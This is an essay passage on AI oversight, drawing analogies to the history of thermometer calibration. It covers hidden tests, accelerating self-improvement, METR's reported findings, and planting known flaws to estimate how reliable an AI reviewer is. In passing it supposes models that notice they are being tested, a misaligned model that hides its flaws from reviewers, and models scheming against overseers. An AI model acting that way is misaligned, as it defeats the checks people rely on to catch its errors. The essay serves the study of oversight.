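Other sciences have ways of coping with subjects that react. Nagarjuna (2026) argues in *From Truth to Trust* that calibrating a physical instrument is the most powerful way to remove such reactions. Medical researchers can't remove these reactions, so they manage them by assigning treatments at random, hiding who received which, and registering their plans in advance. AI developers could similarly hide tests among ordinary tasks, or study samples of real use instead.

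Blinding a patient works because a dummy pill looks like the real one. Hiding a test from a model gets harder with each generation, because the skills that make it a better overseer, such as noticing small inconsistencies, also help it notice that a task is artificial.

### How much time there is to find errors

Wedgwood's pottery scale went without serious challenge for over a decade, and its error did little harm. Chappuis measured the difference between hydrogen and nitrogen thermometers decades after Regnault had treated them as interchangeable. AI developers have much less time to find such errors between one generation of models and the next.

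In November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, the company's benchmark scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Three unreleased models finished training between July and October.

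In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez says that with each round of recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better successors, people have less time to check a model before it starts work on the next one. In the calculation by Engels and colleagues, a 10 per cent risk of losing control in each generation made failure more likely than not by the seventh. If a new generation came every two months, the seventh would arrive in little more than a year.

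The evidence for the speed-up has limits. METR's range is 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic removed from the public report most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate of AI's contribution. Faster AI can also speed up checking, as Chen and colleagues showed with agents that ran for 48 hours at a time. And developers can choose to wait. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a voluntary slowdown, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed.

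More time would help only if errors shrink from one round to the next. Callendar and Le Chatelier could see their corrections shrinking. Forethought asks how to ensure that errors shrink when AI systems judge other AI systems, since subtle errors in the first systems might grow. Nobody has a general answer. The results could also converge on something wrong, as with Fahrenheit's leaky vessel.

Forethought also describes what it calls trust lock-in. People adopt tools they trust, and they come to trust tools that many others have adopted. A mediocre early system could therefore become dominant and hard to displace, especially if its maker has commercial reasons to have it praise itself and disparage its rivals. People choosing between AI advisers may end up relying on one of them for the comparison, whereas Regnault chose between mercury and air using tables of readings that other physicists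 could recalculate.

As a remedy, Forethought recommends open systems whose internal processes and behaviour outsiders can audit. It also suggests that organisations too small to build the best tools could evaluate them publicly, which costs less than building them. But an audit needs its own standard, so it will work better for a forecasting system, whose predictions can be checked against what happens, than for one that judges philosophical arguments.

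### Tests that thermometer makers could not run

Thermometer makers had no bath of known temperature between their fixed points. People who oversee AI can make something similar by planting problems with known answers. Suppose they insert 200 flaws into a large program, and the AI reviewer finds 190 of them, or 95 per cent. If it also finds 38 flaws that nobody planted, the program probably contained about 38 / 0.95 = 40 such flaws, of which the reviewer missed about two.

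The estimate holds only if the planted flaws are as easy to find as the others. If a misaligned model wrote the program and hid its flaws well, the reviewer might catch only half of those. The 38 it found would then be half of 76, leaving 38 in the program. Collins raised the same objection to testing a gravitational-wave detector with artificial pulses. Overseers can reduce the problem by having capable models hide the planted flaws as well as they can, but they can't be sure that this covers every kind of flaw.

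Forecasting offers a cleaner version. Forethought suggests training models only on text from before a certain date, then asking them about later events. The overseers already know what happened, so nobody has to invent the answers.

Overseers can also return a copy of a system to the same starting state and run it again with one detail changed. Regnault could not do this with a mercury thermometer, because strong heating altered the glass. For example, an overseer could give a model the same task with and without a hint that the task is a test, and measure how much the hint changes its behavior.

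We learn less from repeating a run, because repetition averages out luck but doesn't remove errors that the system makes every time. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's repeated attempts by one system at one task either all succeeded or all failed in 83 per cent of cases. Their baseline model, which assumed independent attempts, predicted about 60 per cent.

Finally, researchers can look inside a model, whereas nobody in 1850 could look at the molecules in a thermometer's bulb. *What Makes A Good Measurement Device?* uses thermometry to examine what would make a good tool for this. One common proposal is to have people examine parts of a neural network and write down what they think each part does, then train another network to produce such explanations. The essay compares this to collecting people's reports of how hot things feel and training a network to imitate them, which would produce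 something far less useful than a thermometer.

A thermometer gives a simple number that predicts which way heat will flow. When two objects touch, the one with the higher reading cools and the other warms. On this view, most of the scientific work lies in discovering a pattern that reliable. A commenter doubted that researchers will find one for alignment, since we can measure temperature only because we understand the laws that govern it, and alignment might depend on all of human values. The author replied that alignment may not be the right thing to measure, and that we have to discover which quantities are natural to measure instead of choosing them. It remains unclear whether the measurable quantities will be the ones overseers need.

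Carlsmith is hopeful that AI can help improve these methods, and his proposal is an example of epistemic iteration in Chang's sense. He thinks people should first automate experimental alignment research, which they can evaluate fairly well. They can then use large numbers of automated researchers to test and improve the tools for evaluating everything else, including ways of inspecting models and of detecting those that scheme against their overseers.

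Chen and colleagues' agents corrected bad behaviour when benchmarks already existed, which gives the first step some support. The next step, in which AI helps build the measuring instruments, looks weaker so far. For its November update, METR had models design new evaluations for its researchers to score. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful.
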